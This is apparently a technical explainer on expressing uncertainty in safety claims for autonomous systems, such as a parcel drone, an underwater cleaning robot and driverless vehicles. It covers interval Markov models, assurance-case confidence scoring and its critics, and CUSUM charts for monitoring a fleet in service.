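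Troffaes and colleagues' other example uses invented but typical numbers for an electricity network in north-east England. Two lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only when both fail. National statistics suggest that each line fails between 0.175 and 0.525 times a year, and that 10% to 20% of failures affect both lines. In 12 years, these two lines had 11 failures, three of them double. Combining the statistics with this record, they find that the expected rate of double failures is between 0.19 and 0.24 a year.

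Assuming independence here would have made the estimated rate of double failures far too low. Each line failed about 0.58 times a year. If the failures were independent and each repair took a day, both lines would be out together about once in 500 years, but this happened three times in 12 years. The range from 0.19 to 0.24 is also too narrow for the true rate, since the exact 95% interval for three double failures in 12 years is 0.05 to 0.73 a year.

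### Markov models with interval rates

Multiplying two numbers is enough for one failure followed by one attempt at recovery. Many machines can retry, slow down, skip a task or return to base, and the danger then depends on the order of events. A Markov model represents such a system as a set of states, such as "flying normally" and "position lost", with a rate for each possible move between them. The next move depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there or how long it has been there. If a state has two exits with rates a and b, the system leaves by the exit with rate a with probability

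a / (a + b)

Engineers rarely know these rates exactly. In an interval Markov model, they give each rate a range, and a program called a model checker calculates the resulting range for the whole mission. Suppose that a drone which has lost its position recovers at a rate of 8 to 12 per minute and fails permanently at a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per minute. (This leaves out the 30-second deadline.) The chance of permanent failure is lowest with fast recovery and the lower failure rate:

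0.1 / (0.1 + 12) = 0.8%

It is highest with slow recovery and the higher failure rate:

0.5 / (0.5 + 8) = 5.9%

The drone loses its position between 11 and 102 times per million hours. Combined with the recovery estimates, this gives it a 99.4% to 99.99% chance of completing 1,000 flight hours without an unrecovered loss.

For a larger model, the checker sets up one equation for each state. The chance of eventual failure from a state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is to come next. The chance is 1 for the failure state and 0 for states from which failure is impossible. The checker finds the upper end of the range by using the values within each interval that make failure most likely, then finds the lower end by using those that make it least likely.

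The engineers still have to decide which final states count as success. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that visits four points to measure radiation. The robot slows down if radiation reaches a warning level, and at a critical level it halts and waits for somebody to retrieve it. Halting is a safe outcome if the claim is about collisions, but it leaves the inspection unfinished, and somebody may have to enter a dangerous area to fetch the robot.

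Time limits are difficult to model because, in a simple Markov model, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. If recoveries take 10 seconds on average, the model predicts that 5% of them will take longer than 30 seconds, even if every recovery actually takes exactly 10 seconds. *Correcting for Non-Markovian Asymptotic Effects using Markovian Representation* (2017) examines a similar problem in a system of two parts with common-cause failures, where each repair takes a fixed time. The drone's makers could use the measured recovery times from the 60 tests, or divide "position lost" into several shorter states.

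Repair time also matters for common-cause failures. Troffaes and colleagues assume that repair is immediate, so one line is never still broken when the other fails. Later work on power networks, which *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2017) cites, combines common-cause failures with interval Markov models and allows for repair time.

The structure of the model can be harder to justify than the rates. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses a model checker to calculate the probability that a farm robot injures somebody with ultraviolet light as it moves between rows of plants. The person, the robot and the detection system each act at their own pace, which is difficult to represent in a model with a single clock. Intervals for the rates do not account for errors in how the model represents this timing.

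### A probability in place of a range

Engineers can also carry uncertainty through a model as a probability distribution. Asaadi and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft whose nose wheel must stay within two metres of the centreline. They divided the wheel's possible positions across the runway into nine bands, seven of which lie within the limit. At each moment, the model combines the previous position, the camera image and the neural network's estimates to calculate a probability for each band. The sum of the probabilities for the seven inner bands is the confidence that the aircraft is within its limit.

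When the camera and the network produce data unlike those used to build the model, the model spreads the probability evenly over all nine bands. Seven of the nine bands are acceptable, so the resulting confidence would be 78% even with no useful information about where the aircraft was. Finer bands near the centreline would raise the figure further. A range from 0% to 100% would show the lack of information more clearly, but it wouldn't help the aircraft decide what to do.

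### An underwater robot that replans its mission

The 2025 survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* describes a shift in robotics from checking a fixed design with a model to using the model to choose the robot's actions. Zhao and colleagues combined this idea with interval rates in a simulated underwater robot. The robot inspects six of the chains that hold floating wind turbines to the sea bed, and uses a water jet to clean any chain covered by marine growth. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail harmlessly, or cause catastrophic damage to the chain or the robot. After a harmless failure, the robot can try again or skip the chain.

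Zhao and colleagues treated the rates for inspecting, travelling and preparing another attempt as known. The robot learned ranges for the rates of successful cleaning, failed cleaning and damage, using the two estimators described in the section on Bayesian inference. Before each attempt, it considered different plans, each consisting of a choice to clean or skip every remaining chain. It applied three requirements:

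- The probability of catastrophic damage during the mission must not exceed 5%.
- The expected energy use must not exceed the energy left in the battery.
- Among the plans that meet both limits, the robot chooses one that cleans the most chains.

The model checker calculated two ranges for each plan, one for the probability of damage and one for energy use. The robot rejected a plan if the worse end of either range exceeded its limit. In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot needed three attempts at the third chain.

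| Attempt | Plans that met both limits | Plan chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1 | Cleaning failed |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 3, at random from three equally good plans | Cleaning failed |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 5 | Cleaning succeeded |

Each failure used energy and lowered the estimated chance of success, so fewer plans remained acceptable. By the time the robot was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

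In another example, the robot repeatedly failed to clean a chain. For one plan, the estimated range for the probability of mission success stayed entirely above 95% for three attempts, but its lower end fell below 95% on the fourth. No other plan met the limits either, so the robot skipped the chain. Skipping reduces the risk of damage, but another robot or a human team then has to finish the work.

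The ranges widened with each failed attempt, although more data usually make an interval narrower. Zhao and colleagues explain that the estimated range for the rate of successful cleaning fell much faster than the range for the damage rate. The robot may therefore need many more attempts to finish cleaning, and so spend much longer in a situation where damage is possible.

The damage estimate itself depends on a small part of the prior. Zhao and colleagues gave about 88% probability to an extremely low damage rate, about 10% to rates up to roughly ten times higher, and the remaining 2% or less to anything above that. With a full 2% in the last group, the upper end of the expected damage rate after a time t without damage is about

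0.0075 / t

Almost all of this comes from the last 2%, because the prior doesn't limit how high those rates can be. If the robot has cleaned for some time without damage, the calculation therefore allows about a 0.7% chance of damage in the next period of the same length. This is a cautious treatment of an event that has never happened, but whether a plan meets the 5% limit may then depend on the few percent of belief that the experts thought about least.

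Using expected rates also creates a problem like the one with the two navigation channels. Suppose that the rate of successful cleaning is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per minute. The expected rate is 0.5 per minute, which implies an average cleaning time of two minutes. But cleaning takes an average of 10 minutes at the lower rate and just over one minute at the higher rate, so the overall average is about 5.6 minutes. A model that uses only the expected rate will therefore underestimate the time and energy needed. The ranges in the experiment may cover this error, but the method does not guarantee that they do.

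### Computing cost and what the experiment leaves open

The robot had to analyse 64 plans at the first chain, and the number halved with each chain after that. The computing time followed the same pattern and varied little across ten runs. Zhao and colleagues consider this time reasonable for the mission. The model checker took up nearly all of it, since learning the rates and choosing the best plan took almost no time. The same approach would not suit a much longer mission, because with 20 chains the robot would start with more than a million plans. A practical system would have to examine only a few promising plans or look only a few chains ahead.

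Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more complex robots would have more unknown rates to learn, that building the model takes expertise, and that even partial priors can be hard to obtain.

The mission was simulated. The software platform also runs on real underwater vehicles, but the experimenters set the probabilities and rates that determined how each chain behaved. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can update its estimates, reject plans that become too risky and still finish useful work, but not how often a real robot would damage a chain or whether real cleaning failures follow the assumed model. A strong current, for example, could make every attempt fail for an hour and also push the robot into the chain. To test the 5% limit, researchers would have to compare the predicted damage probabilities with the results of many missions.

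Such missions were still uncommon when *Inspection and maintenance of industrial infrastructure with autonomous underwater robots* surveyed the field. Divers and remotely operated vehicles did most close-range inspection, but the survey describes one autonomous vehicle that had begun to do it.

Two of the same researchers, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), later looked for a better source of priors in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*. They argue that experts find it hard to estimate the individual probabilities in a Markov model but often know how the whole system has performed. In their example, a fruit-picking robot has succeeded on 80% of about 200 past missions and taken 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody recorded its energy use. Their method searches for the probabilities that best reproduce the known results, then uses them to estimate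 energy use.

One known result, such as a success rate, is rarely enough to show how a system fails and recovers. A robot that never retries and one that always retries after a failed pick can both succeed 80% of the time. But the first makes one attempt per fruit and the second averages 1.8, so the second might use almost twice as much energy. The recorded mission time helps to distinguish these cases. Records of ordinary missions are less helpful for rare failures. Thousands of normal deliveries could establish the drone's average flight time very precisely without showing whether a power fault would disable its landing camera.

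### Why the intervals grow too wide

A range for mission success can be much wider than the uncertainty in the rates would justify. This happens when the same unknown appears in several places and the model checker treats each appearance as a separate unknown. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, give an example in which the probability of reaching a certain state is

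p × (1 − p) × q

where p is between 0.3 and 0.6, and q is between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 17.5%, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.7. If the checker treats p and 1 − p as separate unknowns, it can set p to 0.6 in one place and 1 − p to 0.7 in the other. The result is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29.4%, although no single value of p allows this combination.

One remedy is to divide the range of p into pieces and check each one separately. When p is between 0.3 and 0.4, the maximum falls to 19.6%. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it is still 25.2%, so this piece has to be divided further. The checker has to examine at least six models in total to show that the probability is always below 20%. With many unknowns, the number of pieces can become too large to handle.

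Heck and colleagues therefore merge steps that depend on the same unknown before they calculate the range. If p × (1 − p) becomes a single step, its maximum is 0.25, and the checker finds the correct answer of 17.5% at once. In their experiments, merging sped up some calculations by orders of magnitude. Some models with up to 100 unknowns, which the older method could not handle, took only seconds.

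Treating a shared unknown as separate unknowns can thus cause errors in either direction. With intervals, it gives a range that is too wide, so engineers may reject a safe system. With averages, as with the two navigation channels, it gives a failure probability that is too low, so they may accept a dangerous one.

Intervals can also become too wide when engineers calculate a separate bound for every step. Suppose the drone's makers had tested recovery in three parts: noticing the loss, finding clear ground and landing, and each part had passed 60 tests of its own. If they divide the 2.5% risk of error equally among the parts, the upper bound on each part's chance of failure is 7.7%, and the chance that at least one part fails could be as high as 21%. Multiplying this by the bound on losses gives 22 unrecovered losses per million hours, more than twice the limit.

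The same tests support a much better result if the makers analyse them together. Let a, b and c be the failure probabilities of the three parts, each given that the earlier parts have worked. The chance that all 180 tests succeed is

[(1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)]⁶⁰

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a whole recovery succeeds. The bound on failed recoveries is therefore 6.0%, the same as for 60 tests of the complete recovery. If the parts had passed different numbers of tests, the smallest number would determine the bound. This calculation is valid only if each test starts from the conditions that the previous step would leave in practice. A landing test that begins with the drone hovering steadily over clear ground is weak evidence about a landing after the drone has drifted in the wrong direction for 20 seconds.

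## Putting the interval into the assurance case

The drone's makers have calculated, with 95% confidence, that it has at most 6.1 unrecovered losses of position per million flight hours, which is below their limit of 10. A regulator who saw only these numbers could not tell which flights the makers had counted, or what could make the bound false. The makers therefore have to explain both in an argument that includes the bound.

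They might start with this claim: "We are 95% confident that the drone is safe, because it has flown 100,000 hours without an accident." "Safe" also covers falling parcels and burning batteries, which the calculation leaves out. The flights alone support a bound of only 30 per million, since the recovery tests supply the rest. The claim also omits the software version and the weather. A repaired version might read:

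"In daylight, on permitted routes and in wind below its limit, version 3 of the drone has at most 10 unrecovered losses of position per million flight hours. If the listed assumptions are true, the 95% upper bound is 6.1 per million, based on four losses of position in 100,000 flight hours and 60 recovery tests without a failure."

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: at most 10 unrecovered losses per million hours | The bound of 6.1, calculated from the next two rows | The log contains every loss of position | The recorder misses some losses |
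| At most 102 losses of position per million hours | Four losses in 100,000 hours | The losses were independent | One cause produced several of them |
| At most 6.0% of recoveries fail | 60 tests without a failure | The tests represent real losses | A power fault disables the navigation receiver and the landing camera together |
| The evidence applies to future flights | Route, weather and software records | Conditions and software stay the same | The operator opens a foggy coastal route |

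For each defeater, the makers can calculate how severe the problem would have to be before the bound passed the limit. For example, if two causes had each produced two of the four losses, the losses would count as only two independent events. The bound on losses would rise to 144 per million hours and the final result to 8.6, still within the limit. If a single cause had produced all four, the result would be 13.3.

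| Defeater | The bound passes the limit if | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder misses losses | It missed at least five, even if the drone recovered from them all | Known position errors fed into the recorder |
| One cause produced several losses | It produced all four | Dates, places and flight logs |
| A power fault disables both devices | More than about 4% of losses start this way | A wiring analysis and a staged power fault |
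| The new route is foggy | Fog rises from 1% of flight hours to more than 1.6%, and all losses happen in fog | Weather records for the route |

These thresholds apply one at a time, so two smaller problems together could also break the claim.

### Confidence in the bound and in the argument

The 95% confidence level covers only the error from a limited sample. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that its failure probability is below one in 1,000. The 99% holds only if the testers notice every failure and the test demands occur as often as they would in real use. An assessor who doubts either condition should have less than 99% confidence.

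Suppose that, before the flights, an assessor sees a 10% chance that one of the drone's assumptions is false. The chance that the calculated bound will turn out to be wrong could then be as high as

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes probabilities inside the argument, such as a failure rate in the top claim, from an outside judgement of whether the argument is right. It suggests that the outside judgement is redundant when the claim already includes a confidence level. The drone's assurance case still needs that judgement, because the makers calculated their 95% confidence level as if every assumption were certain.

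Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for the effect of being wrong:

overall risk = P × risk if the argument is right + (1 − P) × risk if it is wrong

where P is the confidence in the argument. The makers can use 6.1 per million for the first risk. The second depends on which part of the argument fails.

| If the argument is wrong | Unrecovered losses per million hours | Confidence in the argument needed to stay within the limit |
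|---|---|---|
| The recovery tests are worthless, but the flights still count | 30 | 84% |
| Every recovery fails | 102 | 96% |
| The flight log is also misleading | 1,000, for example | 99.6% |

The makers therefore need much stronger evidence that the flight log is sound than that the recovery tests are representative. The formula does not cover hazards that nobody has listed, such as the loose parcel, so the wider assurance case needs a separate claim that the list of hazards is complete.

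### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby first set out their approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing that conventional assurance cases worked poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims beneath it and a "sideclaim" that states when the step is valid. They then search for defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they also build counter-cases, which argue against the claim, to reduce confirmation bias.

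The engineers must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt with negligible risk. Individually minor doubts can add up, so the engineers must also count them. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable, but 100 might not.

Reviewers assign numbers only after that. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in all the subclaims, or add up the doubts, but these methods always gave very low confidence in the top claim of a large case. In their 2025 method, the calculation depends on how the subclaims support the claim above them. They show the results for three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

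| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each addresses the same risk in a different way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can thus produce almost any answer, so a reviewer has to check the choice of formula before looking at the result. The drone's bound is invalid if any of its four assumptions is false, so averaging the reviewer's confidence in them would be wrong. If the reviewer has 98% confidence in each, multiplying gives 92%, while averaging would give 98%.

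Multiplying the doubts is valid only if the two kinds of evidence would fail independently. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If there is only 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, the combined figure drops to just under 90%, which is lower than for testing alone.

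### Bayesian networks

When the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. The assessor fills in the probabilities, and software updates them when a fact becomes known.

Their example concerns a program that passes its tests. If the specification is wrong, the program and the "oracle" (the standard for judging test results) are both more likely to be wrong. With their invented probabilities, a correct program passes 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time. These probabilities imply 98.5% confidence that the program is correct before any test, and a pass raises this only to 99.5%. Engineers can also use the network to find where to improve the process. If they first check that the specification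 is easy to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time.

The drone's position recorder has the same role as the oracle. If it shares a fault with the navigation system, both could record the same wrong position, and the log would show no error.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up their probabilities. They value such a network mainly for showing how the facts depend on each other. Software cannot generate the network from an assurance case, because the case does not record those dependencies.

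### Leaving some belief uncommitted

An assessor who says "50%" may have balanced evidence or no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these situations by letting the assessor leave some probability uncommitted. Suppose an assessor assigns 0.7 to the recovery tests being representative and 0.1 to their being unrepresentative, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. The belief that the tests are representative is then 0.7, and the plausibility, which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9.

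Dempster's rule combines opinions from independent sources by multiplying them, discarding the contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. If a second reviewer has the same opinion, the combined belief rises to

(0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.90

But if both reviewers only read the same test report, the second adds no evidence. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also object that these methods are used to check an argument's logic, weigh the objections to it and measure its strength all at once.

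Subjective logic is a related method that describes an opinion by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate these from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2. The expected probability is the belief plus, normally, half the uncertainty.

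Suppose the drone's engineers find reports of 18 losses of position on similar drones, and their recovery tests cover the causes of 17 of them. The opinion is 17/20 = 0.85 belief, 1/20 = 0.05 disbelief and 2/20 = 0.10 uncertainty, with an expected probability of 0.90. If they had found only eight reports, all with causes that the tests cover, the opinion would be 0.80 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.20 uncertainty, and the expected probability would again be 0.90. The engineers should add the uncovered cause to their tests in the first case and look for more reports in the second.

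Suppose the engineers also feed 48 known position errors into the recorder and it logs them all. The resulting opinion has belief 0.96, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.04, with an expected probability of 0.98. The first opinion was 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. If the two are independent, subjective logic's multiplication rule combines them into 0.86, 0.05 and 0.09, with an expected probability of 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88.

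The high score comes from evidence that counts against the claim, so it does not mean 88% confidence in the drone's argument. The 0.90 estimates how often the tests will cover the cause of a loss, and the argument needs that share to be very high. If the drone never recovers from causes outside the tests, the claim fails once those causes produce about 4% of losses. They produced one in 18, or 5.6%.

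Herd and Heinemann's own example has a similar problem. A detector found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, and they convert these counts into a belief of 0.956 in a claim about the detector's performance. The data would leave almost no doubt that the detector meets a requirement to find 90% of cones and would refute a claim that it finds 99%, but the formula gives the same belief in both cases. Herd and Heinemann add some uncertainty by hand for doubts about the data set, but the calculation still does not include the requirement.

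### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

The most thorough criticism of confidence scores is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined 12 techniques, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example and then changed the example to see whether the result remained plausible. For nine techniques, they found a change that gave an implausible result. The other three lacked an example that they could reproduce or adapt.

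In one test, Graydon and Holloway used an argument that covered 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, and the score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same.

Another technique calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in safety only fell to 86.4%. A third technique used a questionnaire about the people who had compiled the hazard log. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high score if they had worked independently, had attended the right workshops and had their level of competence well documented.

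Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the scores predict anything. One technique's developers had compared it with the judgements of 31 master's students but did not report whether they used separate data to set it up and to test it. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. No study showed that systems with high scores had fewer accidents. Most of the papers also did not include a minimum score for putting a system into service, so a regulator who received a score of 80% would not know whether to approve the system.

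Graydon and Holloway anticipate several replies from supporters of these techniques. Supporters might say that the techniques fail only in unusual cases, but showing this would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. They might also say that regulators have no alternative, to which Graydon and Holloway answer that a number can attract more trust than a written judgement with equally little evidence behind it. Graydon and Holloway accept that a systematic method may be more repeatable, but argue that repeatability alone is not enough, since a method that always reports "medium confidence" is also repeatable.

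Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples involve arguments they would never score. Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject the worthless hazard evidence during the logical check. In the example with the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies by confidence in the list, so if that confidence were close to zero, the result would be too. They consider relabelling the hazards contrived, because a good argument divides along natural lines, and weaker evidence for each smaller part should lower confidence in that part.

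This answers the most extreme examples, but it is less convincing when a subclaim is only moderately weak. Suppose the claims about 19 hazards each have 99% confidence and the claim about one more has 80%, which a reviewer might still accept as true. The average is 98%, but the probability that all 20 claims are true is only 66% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby would use the average if each hazard were a separate share of the total risk, but someone would still have to decide how large each share is. Their reply also gives no evidence that higher scores go with fewer accidents, which Graydon and Holloway asked for.

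### Arguing in words or scoring

People who prefer to express uncertainty in words can cite the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that engineers were seriously worried about how the shuttle's rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Words can also mislead, as they did before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. This disagreement contributed to the invasion's failure.

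Most engineers seem to prefer words to numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence, with similar results for Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0's scores because they can help to compare arguments even if they have no absolute meaning. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked one of its examples, a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depended on detection (48% confidence), revision of the safety case (81%) and removal (56%). Multiplying these gives 22% confidence in the whole claim. Even if the three figures are rough, they show that better detection would help more than better revision.

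The two camps disagree less than they appear to. NCC Group (2024), a security company that works on Assurance 2.0, says in its slides that the purpose of the numbers is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". Evaluators give the verdict in a signed statement that they judge the system to be adequately safe, or unsafe.

The drone's makers should state each doubt in words and add a number where they can measure something. An engineer can work out what to test from "more than 4% of losses come from a power fault", but not from "confidence in the recovery tests is 0.9", which no later observation could show to be wrong.

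### What published cases quantify

Waymo reports confidence intervals for its crash rates, but its decision to deploy depends on more than these. Waymo (2025) describes 12 acceptance criteria and a governance structure for applying them. The company says no single metric can establish safety, so the criteria combine quantitative and qualitative signals (reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes the decision as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars are in service.

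Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, publishes the top four levels of claims in its safety case. A complete case for trucks that customers own and operate without a driver has about 550 claims, according to Future Transport-News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes simulations of 29 fatal crashes that human-driven trucks started on the route from Dallas to Houston between 2018 and 2022. Aurora concluded that its system would have prevented all 29.

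Even if the simulator were perfect and the 29 crashes were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of such crashes that the system would fail to prevent would be 9.8%. The result also does not show whether the system would cause new kinds of crash that a human driver would not. Aurora says only that there is "a very small risk" of its backups failing together for the same reason. When a requirement fails its test, a board of senior leaders can accept the remaining risk. The same board decides whether to launch, based on a "holistic assessment of safety".

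The Sizewell B reactor is not autonomous, but its licensing offers a comparison outside road transport because much of the debate was public. Regulators relied on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the protection software. Bishop and colleagues found no clear record of how confident the assessors were, or needed to be, in the accepted figure of one failure in 1,000 demands. Tests under realistic conditions supported the figure with high confidence, but only after the reactor was licensed. A government study group later discussed a principle that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

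Dong and colleagues go further in a research assurance case for underwater robots. They start with a numerical safety target for the whole robot and use a fault tree to derive limits for its learned components. But people still have to judge which hazards to include and whether the target is acceptable.

| Case | Quantified | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crash rates with intervals | How the 12 criteria combine into approval |
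| Aurora | Results of tests and simulations | Which remaining risks to accept, and when to launch |
| Sizewell B | Failure probability of the protection software | Confidence in that probability at licensing |
| Underwater robots (research) | System target and component limits | Completeness of the hazards, acceptability of the target |

### Deciding when the interval straddles the limit

Before deciding, a reviewer of the drone's case should ask:

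- Does the claim state the event, exposure unit, conditions, software version, limit and confidence?
- Did the makers choose the calculation and the amount of testing before they saw the results?
- Could the recorder have missed a failure?
- Could one event cause several failures, or both a failure and a failed recovery?
- How wrong would each assumption have to be for the bound to pass the limit?
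- Which defeaters remain open, and who accepted them?
- Does any confidence score change when engineers merge hazards or use another formula?
- Did people independent of the developers check the software and the test programme, as British nuclear regulators require?
- Can the person who signs the approval explain the argument, predict what would change it and list the parts they do not understand? (This is adapted from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*.)

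The reviewer then widens the interval to allow for any open defeaters. For example, if up to 10% of losses could come from the power fault, the drone's upper bound rises from 6.1 to 15.7 per million.

| Widened interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely below the limit | Approve, under the conditions in the claim |
| Entirely above the limit | Refuse |
| Straddles it, and the makers can learn more without endangering the public | Gather the evidence first |
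| Straddles it, but the evidence for a narrower use meets the limit | Approve only that use |
| Straddles it, and neither option is available | Refuse |

Suppose two of the 60 recovery tests had failed. The best estimate would be 1.3 unrecovered losses per million hours and the upper bound 11.8, so the interval would include the limit of 10. Twelve more successful tests would bring the bound below 10, but only if the makers had planned 72 tests from the start, because adding tests after seeing the results gives an unsafe drone another chance to pass. If recoveries really fail one time in 30, the chance of 12 successes in a row is about two in three.

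If both failures happened in strong wind, the makers could instead lower the wind limit. They could not delete the two failures and count the other 58 tests as a clean record, because they chose the new limit in response to those failures. They would need a new series of tests in lighter wind, and they could no longer count the flight hours in stronger wind. If 80,000 hours remained and all four losses had happened in them, the makers would need 46 successful tests to meet the safety limit.

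If the two failures came from a power fault, a lower wind limit would not help, and more deliveries over the town would expose people to the same fault. In that case, the regulator should refuse approval until the makers have separated the power supplies and repeated the tests.

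## Updating the claim while the system is in use

Suppose the regulator approves the parcel drone and the fleet flies 10,000 hours a month. Each month adds evidence, but it may also bring a new route, a worn part or a hazard that nobody listed. To detect such changes, the makers attach safety performance indicators to the assurance case. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach shows that a particular claim may be false. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes using this link between indicators and claims to check whether a safety case's assumptions still hold.

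| Indicator | Claim or assumption it tests | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered losses of position | At most 10 per million hours | Any | Ground the fleet until engineers know the cause |
| Recovery time | The drone recovers within 30 seconds | Any recovery over 20 seconds | Examine the flight log that day |
| Brief signal dropouts | Losses of position are no more frequent than before | A sustained rise | Look for the cause and restrict the affected routes |
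| Share of hours in fog | Conditions stay the same | 1.6% | Stop flights on foggy routes |
| Known errors fed into the recorder | The log contains every loss | Any error missed | Stop counting new hours as evidence |

The makers set the thresholds and responses before release. They also schedule dates for recalculating the intervals and divide the permitted risk of error among those dates.

Grounding the fleet after a single unrecovered loss would seldom interrupt deliveries. Even an acceptable drone will have such a loss eventually, but at 5 per million hours, this fleet would have one only every 20 months on average.

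### Signs that come before the failure

A lagging indicator counts accidents or failures, so it changes only after they have occurred. A leading indicator counts earlier, more common events. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) recommends taking leading indicators from the middle of a fault tree, where smaller failures combine into larger ones. BMW treats frequent emergency stops by its automated cars as a safety concern. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every emergency stop in the customer fleet.

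For the drone, brief signal dropouts could serve this purpose. Suppose they normally occur once per 100 flight hours, or 100 times a month. To detect a rise, the makers can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score. The score starts at zero, rises with each dropout, and falls steadily in between, but never below zero. If the chart is designed to detect a rate that has grown by a factor of r, then

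rise at each dropout = ln(r)

fall per hour = (r − 1) × normal rate per hour

To detect a doubling of the dropout rate, the chart keeps a score that increases by 0.693 with each dropout and decreases by 0.01 with each hour. At the normal rate, the score falls on average. If the rate doubles, the score tends to rise until it reaches an alarm level that the makers chose in advance. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which develops a chart of this kind for medical failures, warns that detection can be slow if the true increase differs from the one the chart assumes.

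A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows the averages for the drone if the score is at zero when the rate doubles. The last column shows the delay if the makers used the same chart to count losses of position, which normally occur 0.4 times a month.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms, counting dropouts | Delay, counting dropouts | Delay, counting losses of position |
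|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 weeks | 1.8 days | 1.2 years |
| 5 | 6 months | 3.3 days | 2.3 years |
| 7 | 3.7 years | 4.9 days | 3.4 years |

Counting unrecovered losses would be much slower. If they normally occurred at 5 per million hours, detecting a doubling would take about ten years, even at the lowest alarm level. But dropouts are useful only for failures that they precede. A power fault that disables the navigation receiver and the landing camera together might produce no extra dropouts.

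Operators usually set the level by the average time between false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that some methods limit the false alarm rate instead, which often makes detection slower. Running more charts also produces more false alarms. If the operator ran a chart at level 5 for each of 20 depots with this many dropouts, the charts together would give a false alarm about every nine days. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) therefore proposes measuring errors relative to the expected monitoring time.

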